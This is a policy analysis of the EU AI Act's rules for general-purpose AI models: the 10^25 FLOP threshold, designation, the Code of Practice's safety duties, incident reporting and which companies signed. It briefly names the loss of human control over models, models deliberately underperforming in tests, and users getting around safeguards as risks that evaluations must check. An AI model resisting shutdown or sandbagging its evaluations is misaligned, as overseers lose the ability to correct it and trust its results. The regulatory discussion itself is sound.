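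Very little of extraction fairness remains in the Act beyond the training summary. EU copyright law already lets rights holders forbid the use of their work for text and data mining, and the Act requires providers to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. Rights holders therefore have to object in advance, or a provider with lawful access to their work may mine it without their authorisation. The Act goes further than Parliament proposed in one respect, because the summary must cover all training content, not only copyrighted works.

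Parliament's text came closest to solving the problem of contract terms, in an Article 28a that negotiators later dropped. According to the version on EUR-Lex, small companies would not have been bound by unfair terms that a supplier imposed on them. Unfair terms included those that passed on fines under the Act, excluded liability for gross negligence, or let the supplier alone decide whether its documentation was good enough. The supplier would have had to prove that it had not imposed the term. This would have helped the twelve-employee firm that sells CV-screening software, but the article covered only products built into high-risk systems and did nothing for private users.

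The Act keeps a weaker rule in Article 25, which requires the provider of a high-risk system and its supplier to set out in writing what information and assistance the supplier will give. Nobody checks whether the agreement is fair. The same article also keeps a small part of the old disclaimer. If a customer turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must normally hand over the necessary information, unless it had clearly specified that the system should not be changed in that way.

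### The high-risk rules move back

The rules for models were the last major part added to the Act, but they became enforceable before the rules for high-risk systems. The Commission's power to enforce the model rules and the rules for high-risk uses in Annex III were both originally due to start on 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted on 8 July 2026 and in force from 27 July, delayed the Annex III rules by 16 months, to December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products by a year, to August 2028.

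The Commission had proposed the change in November 2025, and the negotiations nearly took too long. According to a note by the Council of the EU, the second round of talks, on 28 April 2026, ended without agreement. Five topics were still open, including the ban on sexual deepfakes and the treatment of AI in products covered by other safety laws. None concerned the duties of model providers.

Those duties could go ahead because what they depended on was ready. The Commission is the sole supervisor for the model rules, and the Code of Practice was ready in 2025. High-risk systems need technical standards and working authorities in 27 countries, and these were late. Spain's choice of central supervision in 2023 therefore unexpectedly helped the model rules go ahead. The order of the rules reflects this difference in readiness and does not show that the EU judged models more dangerous than hiring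 software.

The model's provider must already give the CV-screening firm information, unless the model is an exempt open-source one or is old enough that the provider has until August 2027 to comply. That information is meant partly to help the firm meet the high-risk requirements, but those do not apply until December 2027. Article 25 is in the postponed part of the Act, so the duty to sign a written agreement with the supplier is postponed too. The law that postponed this duty also added fines for breaching it.

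The gap can also last beyond 2027. If the firm puts its software on the market before the new date, the high-risk rules will apply only once it significantly changes the design. Other copies of the same product can stay on sale without additional obligations. Systems intended for public authorities are the exception and must comply by August 2030. A firm that rents its model may find it hard to keep its product unchanged for long, because developers regularly withdraw old models. The law does not specify whether switching to a newer model counts as a significant change.

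Helberger and Diakopoulos feared that duties would begin only once someone put a model to a risky use. Instead, the EU's duties for models apply before its duties for risky uses. A job applicant whom the software ranks unfairly can rely on data protection and discrimination law, but the AI Act does not require the firm to test the ranking for bias until December 2027. The model's provider has to look for that bias only if its model is in the upper level and the bias counts as a systemic risk.

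## Does the Act single out the right models?

A model usually enters the Act's upper level because of one number, the amount of computation used to train it. A provider can work this number out before the model exists, which is its main advantage. But it doesn't measure how well the model performs or how many people rely on it.

### What the Act means by systemic risk

Article 3 of the Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It defines a "systemic risk" as a risk specific to those capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products built on it. The impact may come from the models' reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

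Help with making a biological weapon fits this definition well, because much of that help could come only from a very capable model. A slanted account of an election fits less well because, although it could mislead millions of people, a mediocre model can produce one too.

### Two ways into the upper level

Article 51 places a model in the upper level if it has high-impact capabilities. Under the Act, the Commission is expected to specify technical tools and benchmarks for judging this. In the meantime, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual calculations such as an addition or a multiplication.

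The Commission can also put a model in the upper level by decision, which the Act calls designation. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. It has to find that the model's capabilities *or impact* are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, with regard to the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters, which are the values a model learns in training;
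- the quality or size of the training data;
- the amount of training compute;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text or images;
- its results in tests, including how well it learns new tasks and how autonomously it works;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to the model;
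- the number of registered end users.

A model that reaches 10,000 business users is presumed to have a high impact on the market, but unlike a model that passes the compute threshold, it stays in the lower level until the Commission decides otherwise. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, find it unclear which other circumstances would lead to a designation. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, adds that the Annex contains no instructions for weighing the criteria against each other. A company with a popular but modest model therefore has little way of knowing whether the Commission will designate it.

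### Notifying and objecting

A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that its model will meet the compute threshold. This may be long before training ends, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) expect providers to estimate the total training compute before the main training run begins. The notification has to give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

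The provider can argue in its notification that the model should "exceptionally" stay out of the upper level. The provider carries the burden of proof, and the duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case. Test results, or forecasts of them, can help show that the model is not among the most advanced. If the Commission accepts the argument, the provider must notify it again when the facts change substantially.

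Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider can count its safeguards towards the duty to reduce risks but cannot use them to escape that duty. Hacker and colleagues instead interpret the Act as requiring an actual systemic risk as well as high-impact capabilities, and suggest that a model with near-perfect guardrails might not pose one. The Commission's position makes more sense because safeguards can fail or become less effective as users find ways around them, and a provider outside the upper level would have no duty under the Act to check whether they still work.

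A provider whose model the Commission has designated on the Annex XIII criteria can ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has new reasons. If a provider fails to notify a model above the compute threshold, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the provider. The Commission has been able to accept objections and designate models since August 2025. It is hard to tell from public sources whether it has done either.

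### Working out the number

For many language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model processes. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, and working backwards to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

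| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Presumed to pose systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes |
| B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | No |

Model B is still a general-purpose model. The guidelines start the lower level at about 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate language or turn text into images or video, and Model B used 63 times that amount. Its provider therefore has only the basic duties.

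The formula applies to "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, so they need less compute than their size suggests. For these, a provider can estimate compute from the hardware instead, multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. By the guidelines' figures for Nvidia's H100, a common chip, 10,000 H100s running at half their peak speed would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over three weeks.

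The guidelines allow an error of 30 per cent either way. Model A's true figure could be as low as 8.4 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. Model B's could be no higher than about 8.2 × 10^24, which is still below it. A provider that estimated 8 × 10^24 in good faith might have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, and would have no reason to notify anyone.

Martino Lena (2026) objects in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that what "frontier" means still depends partly on providers' own criteria. The compute threshold depends on them less than most of the Act's concepts do, because the Act sets the number and the Commission has published the method for counting compute. But the provider does the counting, and outsiders often cannot check it.

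### What goes into the total

The threshold applies to "cumulative" compute, so the main training run is only part of the total. The guidelines treat the provider's later improvements to the model as part of the same model's lifecycle. For example, if a provider used 8 × 10^24 FLOP in the main run and 3 × 10^24 in later training to teach the model to reason, the model would cross the threshold, even if it was already on sale.

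| Counts towards the total | Does not count |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Evaluations and red-teaming |
| Generating private synthetic data, including examples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any existing models whose parameters go into the new one | Training a larger "parent" model used for distillation |
| | Failed experiments that only taught the developers something |

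Synthetic data is training material generated by another model. Distillation means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. How the guidelines treat them matters because many developers now use these methods to make their small models.

Suppose a developer trains a large model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer then trains a small model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including 2 trillion generated by the large model. Training the small model takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating the synthetic text takes about 2 × 10^24, since it needs only two operations per parameter for each token. The total is 3.8 × 10^24, well below the threshold, because the large model's training doesn't count.

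If the large model had written all 10 trillion tokens, generating them alone would have taken 10^25 FLOP and put the small model in the upper level. The guidelines therefore place some distilled models in that level, but only when the developer uses a great deal of private synthetic text. If the developer published the text, the compute used to generate it would not count.

The guidelines also generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Model A, that would be 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or further training on nearly 7 trillion tokens. The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach this level. Removing an open model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of that compute and may increase the risk far more than a modification that meets the threshold. The test is only indicative,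 so the Commission could still treat a company that removes safeguards as a provider, but it has given companies little reason to expect this.

### Compute and capability

Training compute is an indirect measure of what a model can do, and better training methods make it less reliable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. An expert said in a comment published by the law firm Pinsent Masons in 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown that frontier capabilities were possible with less compute.

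Epoch AI's figures give a rough idea of how closely training compute tracks test scores. Many developers do not disclose their training compute, so the group estimates it from test scores. It checked this method on models whose compute is known. DeepSeek-V2 took about 10^24 FLOP to train but scored like a model trained with 4.6 times as much. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10^25, above the threshold. On average, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2. Compute and test scores are clearly related, but a model slightly below the threshold may perform as well as one slightly above it.

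Carey points out another weakness, which is that a developer can have a model use more computation on each answer instead of in training. This may make the model more capable without adding to its training compute. Epoch AI does not use test scores to estimate the training compute of reasoning models, because these models use so much computation to answer.

The European Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect measure but defends it on practical grounds. Its questions and answers from March 2025, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, explain that providers plan their compute in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. Test scores are available only once there is a model to test, and a developer can train a model to do well or badly on a particular test. Reaching 10^25 FLOP also cost tens of millions of euros in 2024, so the threshold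 spares universities and most small companies.

These are good reasons to use compute as a first filter, but weaker reasons to make it the only automatic test, which Article 51 does not require. The Commission could add benchmarks to cover unusually capable small models once those models are finished. Their providers would get less warning but could still assess the risks before release.

### A fixed number and a moving frontier

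Epoch AI has identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out. The newest models on the list date from about May 2025, so the number is now higher. The list also covers the whole world and includes a model that was still in training, so it does not show how many providers have duties in the EU. Carey put the number at around 25 in 2025.

Forecasts suggest that the number of models in the upper level will grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects 103 to 306 models above the threshold by the end of 2028. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross it in the coming months.

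The definition of high-impact capabilities moves with the frontier, while the compute threshold stays the same until someone changes it. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, about 38 times as much as Model A. If Model A came out today, it would be presumed under the Act to match the most advanced models, though it almost certainly would not. Its provider would have a good argument for leaving the upper level, since the Commission is expected under the guidelines to consider how far a model exceeds the threshold. The longer the threshold stays the same, the more providers will be able to make this argument, and the more individual cases the Commission will have to decide.

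The Act could instead set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Among the models with a compute figure in Epoch AI's list, only Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were above that level. The change would have excluded both of the listed Mistral models, but also GPT-4o, which was then one of the most widely used models in the world. The reduction would also be temporary, because Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, roughly as many as Epoch AI's list contained above 10^25 in mid-2025. It projects more than 200 by 2030, or between 61 and 528 if investment is much lower or higher than expected.

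*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has warned about the technology's dangers, also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief governments that September. In October, its research service published a collection of expert reports, including one on compute thresholds (European Commission, 2025).

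By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, and there has been no public sign of a new threshold since. Yet under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds by delegated act, a kind of secondary law, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can begin without a new proposal or a vote in Parliament, though Parliament and the Council can object to the result.

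There is a case for waiting before raising the threshold. A model that could help someone carry out a cyberattack can still do so after a better one appears. If only the most advanced models can pose systemic risk, older ones lose that status although their dangers and uses remain the same, which Hacker and colleagues call the "moving target problem". The fixed threshold prevents this for now, because the presumption continues to cover older models above 10^25. Raising it would leave fewer providers with duties but would not reduce the risks from the models no longer covered. The Commission could justify a higher threshold if it had evidence that models in the lower range were safe, or that society had adapted to them. France and Germany's concern for local companies is a reason to make the duties lighter for smaller providers, which can be done without assuming that their models are harmless.

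### Is the definition circular?

Carey criticizes the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities as well as its compute threshold. He argues that the definition is circular because it covers capabilities that exceed those of the best current models. Regulators can therefore only compare a new model with earlier ones, he argues, and the law is always behind the technology. He calls the compute threshold "empty" because it does not identify the dangers the law is meant to prevent.

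He is right about the definition, which ranks models against each other without specifying any ability that makes one dangerous. The most advanced models would have high-impact capabilities even if they were harmless, and the rest would not, even if they could help to make a pathogen. Hacker and colleagues add that when progress slows and many models perform about equally well, it becomes unclear which are the most advanced.

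Carey's objection to the threshold is weaker. A threshold can work without explaining the risks, because it determines who has to assess them, and other rules can specify which risks to assess. Carey also says the threshold wrongly assumes that models below it pose no systemic risk. The Act doesn't assume this, because it lets the Commission designate those models as posing systemic risk. His criticism would be fair if the Commission never used that power.

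More serious problems come from the requirement that a risk be *specific* to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues distinguish three ways to read it, which lead to very different results:

- **The kind of risk must be new.** A risk counts only if less advanced models do not pose it at all. This would exclude most of the usual examples, since older models can already help with cyberattacks or disinformation.
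- **The level of risk must be higher.** A risk counts if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models. Help with biological weapons would count if the best models gave an attacker much more of it than older ones do.
- **The capability only has to be present.** A risk counts if it comes from something the most advanced models can do, even if others can do it too. Writing text would be enough, so invented facts and large-scale discrimination could count.

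They would prefer the widest reading but conclude that the law requires the one about the level of risk. This fits recital 110 of the Act, which states that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities, and the guidelines, which treat high-impact capabilities as a feature that distinguishes the most advanced models.

Oddly, this reading excludes some harms even when they are widespread. Suppose the best models invent facts less often than older ones, but many more people rely on them. The harm to society could be enormous, but the risk would not be specific to advanced capabilities, because weaker models make the same mistakes more often. Likewise, if a leading model and an older one both rank women's CVs below men's, the bias does not count as systemic, however many employers use the leading one. Hacker and colleagues give sexual deepfakes, the subject of the EU's 2026 ban, as a real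 example of harm outside the definition, because image models that were never at the frontier have produced them.

The definition also requires a significant impact on the "Union market", meaning the EU's single market. Hacker and colleagues note that this requirement fits badly with harm to dignity or democracy, which may have no clear economic effect. They propose reading "market" broadly, because EU law builds protection of fundamental rights into the market. The DSA has the same legal basis in the EU treaties but no such condition, so lawmakers could have left the condition out of the AI Act.

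### Would scale of use catch different models?

A category based on use, which Helberger and Diakopoulos's argument points towards, would overlap with the Act's upper level because the most popular chatbots tend to run on very capable models. But a use test and a compute test would each catch some models that the other misses. The table applies both tests to four invented models, with Spain's thresholds of 10,000 business users or 45 million end users as the use test.

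| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Users in the EU | Above the compute threshold? | Above the use threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model behind a leading chatbot | 3 × 10^26 | 150 million people | Yes | Yes |
| New laboratory's first model | 5 × 10^25 | 300 businesses | Yes | No |
| Small distilled assistant installed on phones | 4 × 10^24 | 60 million people | No | Yes |
| University's open model | 10^24 | Unknown | No | Cannot tell |

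The number of users cannot replace capability as the criterion. If the new laboratory's model can help design a pathogen, a single customer could cause a disaster, so a duty that began at 45 million users would come far too late. Kierans and colleagues argue that such capabilities can be dangerous even before release, for example if someone steals the model or the developer uses it internally without much oversight.

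The phone assistant may be unable to help with weapons, but if its answers are consistently slanted, it could affect society more than a much more capable model with few users would. Nobody has to check for that slant unless the Commission designates the model as posing systemic risk under the Act or another law requires it.

The Commission acknowledged this gap in its answers from March 2025, where it said that models below the threshold may pose systemic risks through their reach, their scalability or the tools developers build around them. Article 51 supports this, because it allows designation for an equivalent *impact*. But Article 3 still limits systemic risk to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. The guidelines let a provider object to its classification by showing that its model lacks such capabilities, since a model without them cannot pose systemic risk as the Act defines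 it. The phone assistant's provider could make the same argument in court against a designation based on reach.

The provider might not need to win that case. A designated provider has to assess and reduce systemic risks as Article 3 defines them. If the assistant's only dangers are ones that weaker models share, its provider could accept the designation, write a short assessment and report that it had found no systemic risks. The Commission could reasonably reply that the broader reading of "specific" must be right, because designation for impact would otherwise be pointless. But its own guidelines support the narrower reading.

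Use is also hard to count for models. A developer that rents out its model knows its business customers but may not know who uses those customers' products. Nobody has to register to run a downloaded open model. One chatbot may switch between several models during a conversation, so its users cannot be counted toward just one of them. These problems are much smaller for finished products, because sellers usually know how many people use them. A threshold based on use would therefore work better for systems, as in Spain's third level, than for models.

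Hacker and colleagues suggest defining systemic risk by the harm it could do to society, and stating separately which providers have to deal with it. The criteria for coverage could include compute, test results, release date and company size. The EU could then start with the largest models without implying that smaller ones are harmless. Under this definition, the Commission could designate the phone assistant because of its 60 million users, and the provider would have to look for the slant.

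This change would require Parliament and the Council to amend Article 3. The Commission can use delegated acts to move the compute threshold, add benchmarks and update the Annex XIII criteria, but not to alter the essential elements of a law.

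## What must providers now monitor and report?

Once a model is in the upper level, its provider has four duties in addition to the basic ones. Under the rule on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, the provider must:

- evaluate the model by standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, release or use;
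- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible remedies;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice lists the risks to look for and sets deadlines in days, neither of which Article 55 does. Independent experts drafted the chapter over nine months, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models. Signing the Code is voluntary.

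### Before release

Suppose a company is training a new model for its chatbot and expects it to cross the compute threshold. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, available in full on the Future of Life Institute's page, first requires the company to write a framework, a standing document on how it manages systemic risk. The framework sets the points at which the company will run quick tests, defines levels of risk, and estimates when one of its models will pass the highest level reached so far. The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before release, and must review it at least once a year.

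The company then identifies the model's systemic risks. Every signatory has to assess four:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model could enable attacks or accidents, for example by making a weapon easier to design or obtain.
- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model could enable sophisticated, large-scale cyberattacks, for example by finding security flaws automatically.
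- **Harmful manipulation:** the model could enable someone to strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The company also has to search for other systemic risks. For each one it identifies, it works out how the harm could occur, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. The testers have to bring out the model's full abilities and guard against it deliberately underperforming. Under the chapter, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

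Independent evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The company can skip this testing if the new model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. The second exception could become important if few qualified evaluators exist. A company that uses it must treat the missing tests as an extra source of uncertainty.

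The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable. For the four mandatory risks, it has to define measurable levels based on what the model can do, including at least one level the model has not reached. It also has to leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something or users get around its safeguards. If a risk is not acceptable, the company may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment. The company sets the limit for acceptable risk itself, though, and only has to justify it to the AI Office.

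The company also defines which attackers it will protect the model against. These must include insiders and a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The chapter does not name foreign intelligence services, but it requires protection against other attackers the company expects. A model is exempt from these security requirements if anyone can already download a more capable one.

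The company sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases the model. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that would change. It also contains the test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. These samples let the office check some of the company's conclusions against what the model did, which readers of the platforms' published DSA reports usually cannot do. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version without delay.

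### After release

The company must keep gathering information about the model's abilities and effects. The chapter's suggested methods include collecting user feedback, paying people who find faults, watching public forums, and analysing usage in ways that protect privacy. These are examples, so the company does not have to scan every conversation.

If a provider puts its model into its own chatbot, it must monitor the model there as well. This partly makes up for the Act's focus on models instead of products. But a company that rents a model and sells a popular chatbot under its own name has no such duty.

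Providers must also give independent evaluators free access to the model after release, including a version with as few safeguards as possible, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed. Providers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. This access helps evaluators find out what a model can do, but it is less useful for studying how the model affects society because the chapter does not give researchers a right to usage data.

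The company must update its Model Report whenever something seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, twice as often as the DSA requires platforms to assess their risks. However, it can skip the six-monthly update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. If more people come to depend on an unchanged model, the company has to update the report only if it notices that this has undermined its earlier conclusions.

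Serious incidents have separate deadlines:

| What the model directly or indirectly led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

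The deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and the company must report if it reasonably suspects that the model contributed. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed and what the company is doing about it, but the company can analyze the causes later. It then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

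Because the reporting deadline depends on when a company becomes aware of an incident, a company could benefit from not looking for incidents. The chapter reduces this problem by requiring signatories to check sources such as police reports, news, social media and incident databases, and to make it easier for customers and users to report incidents.

The company must also make particular people responsible for all this. It can do this by having a board committee oversee systemic risk, the heads of research or products manage it, and a senior executive outside those departments monitor them. An internal auditor or similar officer then checks the arrangement for the board. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, explains how to interpret these rules and includes a detailed checklist. Companies had signed the Code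 more than a year earlier, so they first had to work out many of these details themselves.

Outsiders see much less of the process than the AI Office does. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information.

### Who signed

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* had reported slightly more in summer 2025. Many of the 21 probably have no model in the upper level, so the safety chapter does not affect them yet. The chapter's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers worldwide would have to assess systemic risks.

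Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* quotes the company's statement that it "supports AI safety". xAI must show by other means that it complies with the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign any of the Code. According to Newswav, it complained that the Code would hold back innovation and that Europe was taking the wrong approach to AI. The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the Commission's list of signatories either.

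Article 55 also applies to these companies if they offer models with systemic risk in the EU. A company that does not sign the Code can choose its own methods, but it has to convince the Commission that they are adequate. Signing does not prove compliance, either. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI published an outline of how its work matches the Code. Such an outline is useful, but it is the company's own account.

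### Four risks or an open search?

Helberger and Diakopoulos wanted providers to watch for harms that nobody had predicted, including harms to privacy, creativity and public debate. The four mandatory risks are much narrower. The first drafts of the Code also included infringements of fundamental rights, according to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The third draft, from March 2025, moved these from the mandatory list to an optional one. The optional list included risks to free expression, non-discrimination, privacy and the environment, according to an opinion article in Tech Policy Press.

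Lawmakers who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, that it was "never the intention" to make the assessment of risks to rights and democracy voluntary (*Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, 2025). They worried that providers might adopt more extreme political positions or make election manipulation easier. Self-assessment is especially difficult in that case because the provider would be judging the effects of its own political choices.

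The digital-rights group CDT made the legal argument in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), noting that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly mentions fundamental rights and that recital 110 gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples. A joint letter from civil-society groups, which CDT (2025) also published, cites an international scientific report that calls biased answers, privacy violations and sexual images made without consent "already well established" harms of general-purpose AI.

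That evidence shows that the harms are real, but it supports the critics' case less than it seems to. The harms are well established partly because older and weaker models cause them too, and the Act limits systemic risk to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. The critics are right that the law covers fundamental rights, but a risk to those rights must also be specific to those capabilities to count as systemic.

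Gilbert + Tobin also summarises the drafters' argument that downstream providers should be responsible for applications that infringe human rights, because customers use general-purpose models in many ways that developers do not know about. This is reasonable for CV screening, but not for a model that has memorised medical records or gives slanted accounts of an election, because those faults can appear without any downstream provider.

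Another practical argument for the short list is that a duty must be specific enough for someone to check. The DSA's record supports this, since the Commission's case against Temu rested on laboratory tests. The AI Office can likewise ask whether a new model gives a novice more help with a pathogen than the previous one did, but it would struggle to check a general statement that a model does not harm public debate.

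But this defence does not explain why these four risks are on the list. Bias in ranking CVs is easier to measure than loss of control, so discrimination would have been a good candidate if the aim had been to choose risks that regulators can check. The list fits better with a concern for very severe harm.

The final Code is a compromise. Signatories must now search for other risks, drawing on a list of examples that includes most of the risks that had been optional. They then decide which of these risks meet the Act's definition. The table uses the reading of "specific" that Hacker and colleagues think the law requires, under which a risk must be significantly greater in the most advanced models.

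| Possible harm | One of the four mandatory risks? | Among the examples for the wider search? | Does it count as systemic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with designing a pathogen | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
| Unintended slant in answers about an election | Probably not, because manipulation has to be strategic | Yes, under democratic processes | Doubtful, since weaker models do it too |
| Ranking women's CVs below men's | No | Yes, under non-discrimination | Doubtful, for the same reason |
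| Revealing private medical records | No | Yes, under privacy | Possibly, if the most advanced models memorise more |
| Teenagers' dependence on a chatbot | Usually not | Yes, under public mental health | Possibly, if more capable models create stronger dependence |
| Less original writing and art | No | No, though "society as a whole" could cover it | Unclear |

A provider can therefore consider the election slant and then drop it. The provider must describe in its Model Report how it identified risks, so the AI Office can question the decision, but the public may never learn of it. WITNESS, a human-rights organisation, considers the final text a significant step forward and an important answer to civil society's demands. The text improves on the third draft but falls short of the open-ended monitoring that Helberger and Diakopoulos proposed.

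Incident reporting also brings fundamental rights back into the Code. For instance, if a model's bias contributed to unlawful discrimination in hiring, its provider might have to report this within 15 days of finding out. This duty helps the AI Office learn about such cases, but only after someone has been harmed.

### What experts expected in 2024

For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), which predates the Code, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues searched the literature for measures that could reduce systemic risks and settled on 27 after a workshop in California. They then asked 76 experts in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons risks, and discrimination and bias to rate how well each measure would work against four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and harmful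 bias and discrimination.

At least 91 per cent considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible. The table shows the lowest and highest agreement across the four risks for the eight measures that stood out, and how the Code treats each one.

| Measure | Experts who agreed it would work | Treatment in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% | Incident reports required |
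| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% | Required |
| Outside audit of the model before release | 62–87% | Outside evaluation required, with exceptions |
| Outside assessment of the company's testing | 63–83% | Outside assurance "as appropriate" |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% | Mentioned as a sign of a healthy company culture |
| Clear responsibility for risk within the company | 59–79% | Required |
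| Limits on risk set by a third party | 51–78% | Company sets its own limits |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% | One example of a safeguard |

The overlap between the survey and the Code is weak evidence that the Code's measures are the right ones. The survey measured opinions, and only about 8 per cent of the experts worked in industry. It also assumed that the law would require the measures, that companies would carry them out well, and that competent regulators would supervise them. Three of its authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. Another, Rishi Bommasani, later worked on the Code, although the paper describes the survey as unrelated to that work.

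By signing, many leading developers have since shown that they are willing to accept most of these measures, at least on paper. The survey's assumptions that the measures would be carried out well now look optimistic. The DSA's first audits showed that an outside audit can be based on little evidence, and the safety chapter's drafters warned in July 2025 that the AI Office needed many more experts. They wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people.

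The survey is also relevant to the dispute over fundamental rights. At least 70 per cent of the experts thought that incident reports and pre-release assessments would reduce harmful bias, and at least 62 per cent thought the same of outside audits. They evidently did not think that only downstream providers could deal with bias.

### No monitoring below the upper level

Providers of ordinary general-purpose models have none of these monitoring duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which includes the 2026 amendments, the Act still requires them only to keep documentation, have a copyright policy, publish a training summary and cooperate with the authorities. Meyers and colleagues add that the Act does not require these providers and the companies that use their models to tell each other about serious incidents.

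Suppose a firm builds a companion chatbot on a model below the compute threshold, and the chatbot persuades a user to stop taking her medication, which puts her in hospital. If the model had been in the systemic-risk category, its provider would have had to report the incident within 15 days of learning that the model was involved. With an ordinary model, the chatbot firm may have to report a suspected risk under general market surveillance rules, but it does not have to tell the model's provider. The provider does not have to warn other firms whose chatbots may have the same fault.

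Meyers and colleagues think lawmakers may have left these duties out on purpose, to limit the regulatory burden and give responsibility to the companies with better access to information. This makes sense for a university group that publishes a model for download and cannot see who uses it, but less sense for a company that sells access to a model through its own interface, because it knows its customers and can contact all of them.

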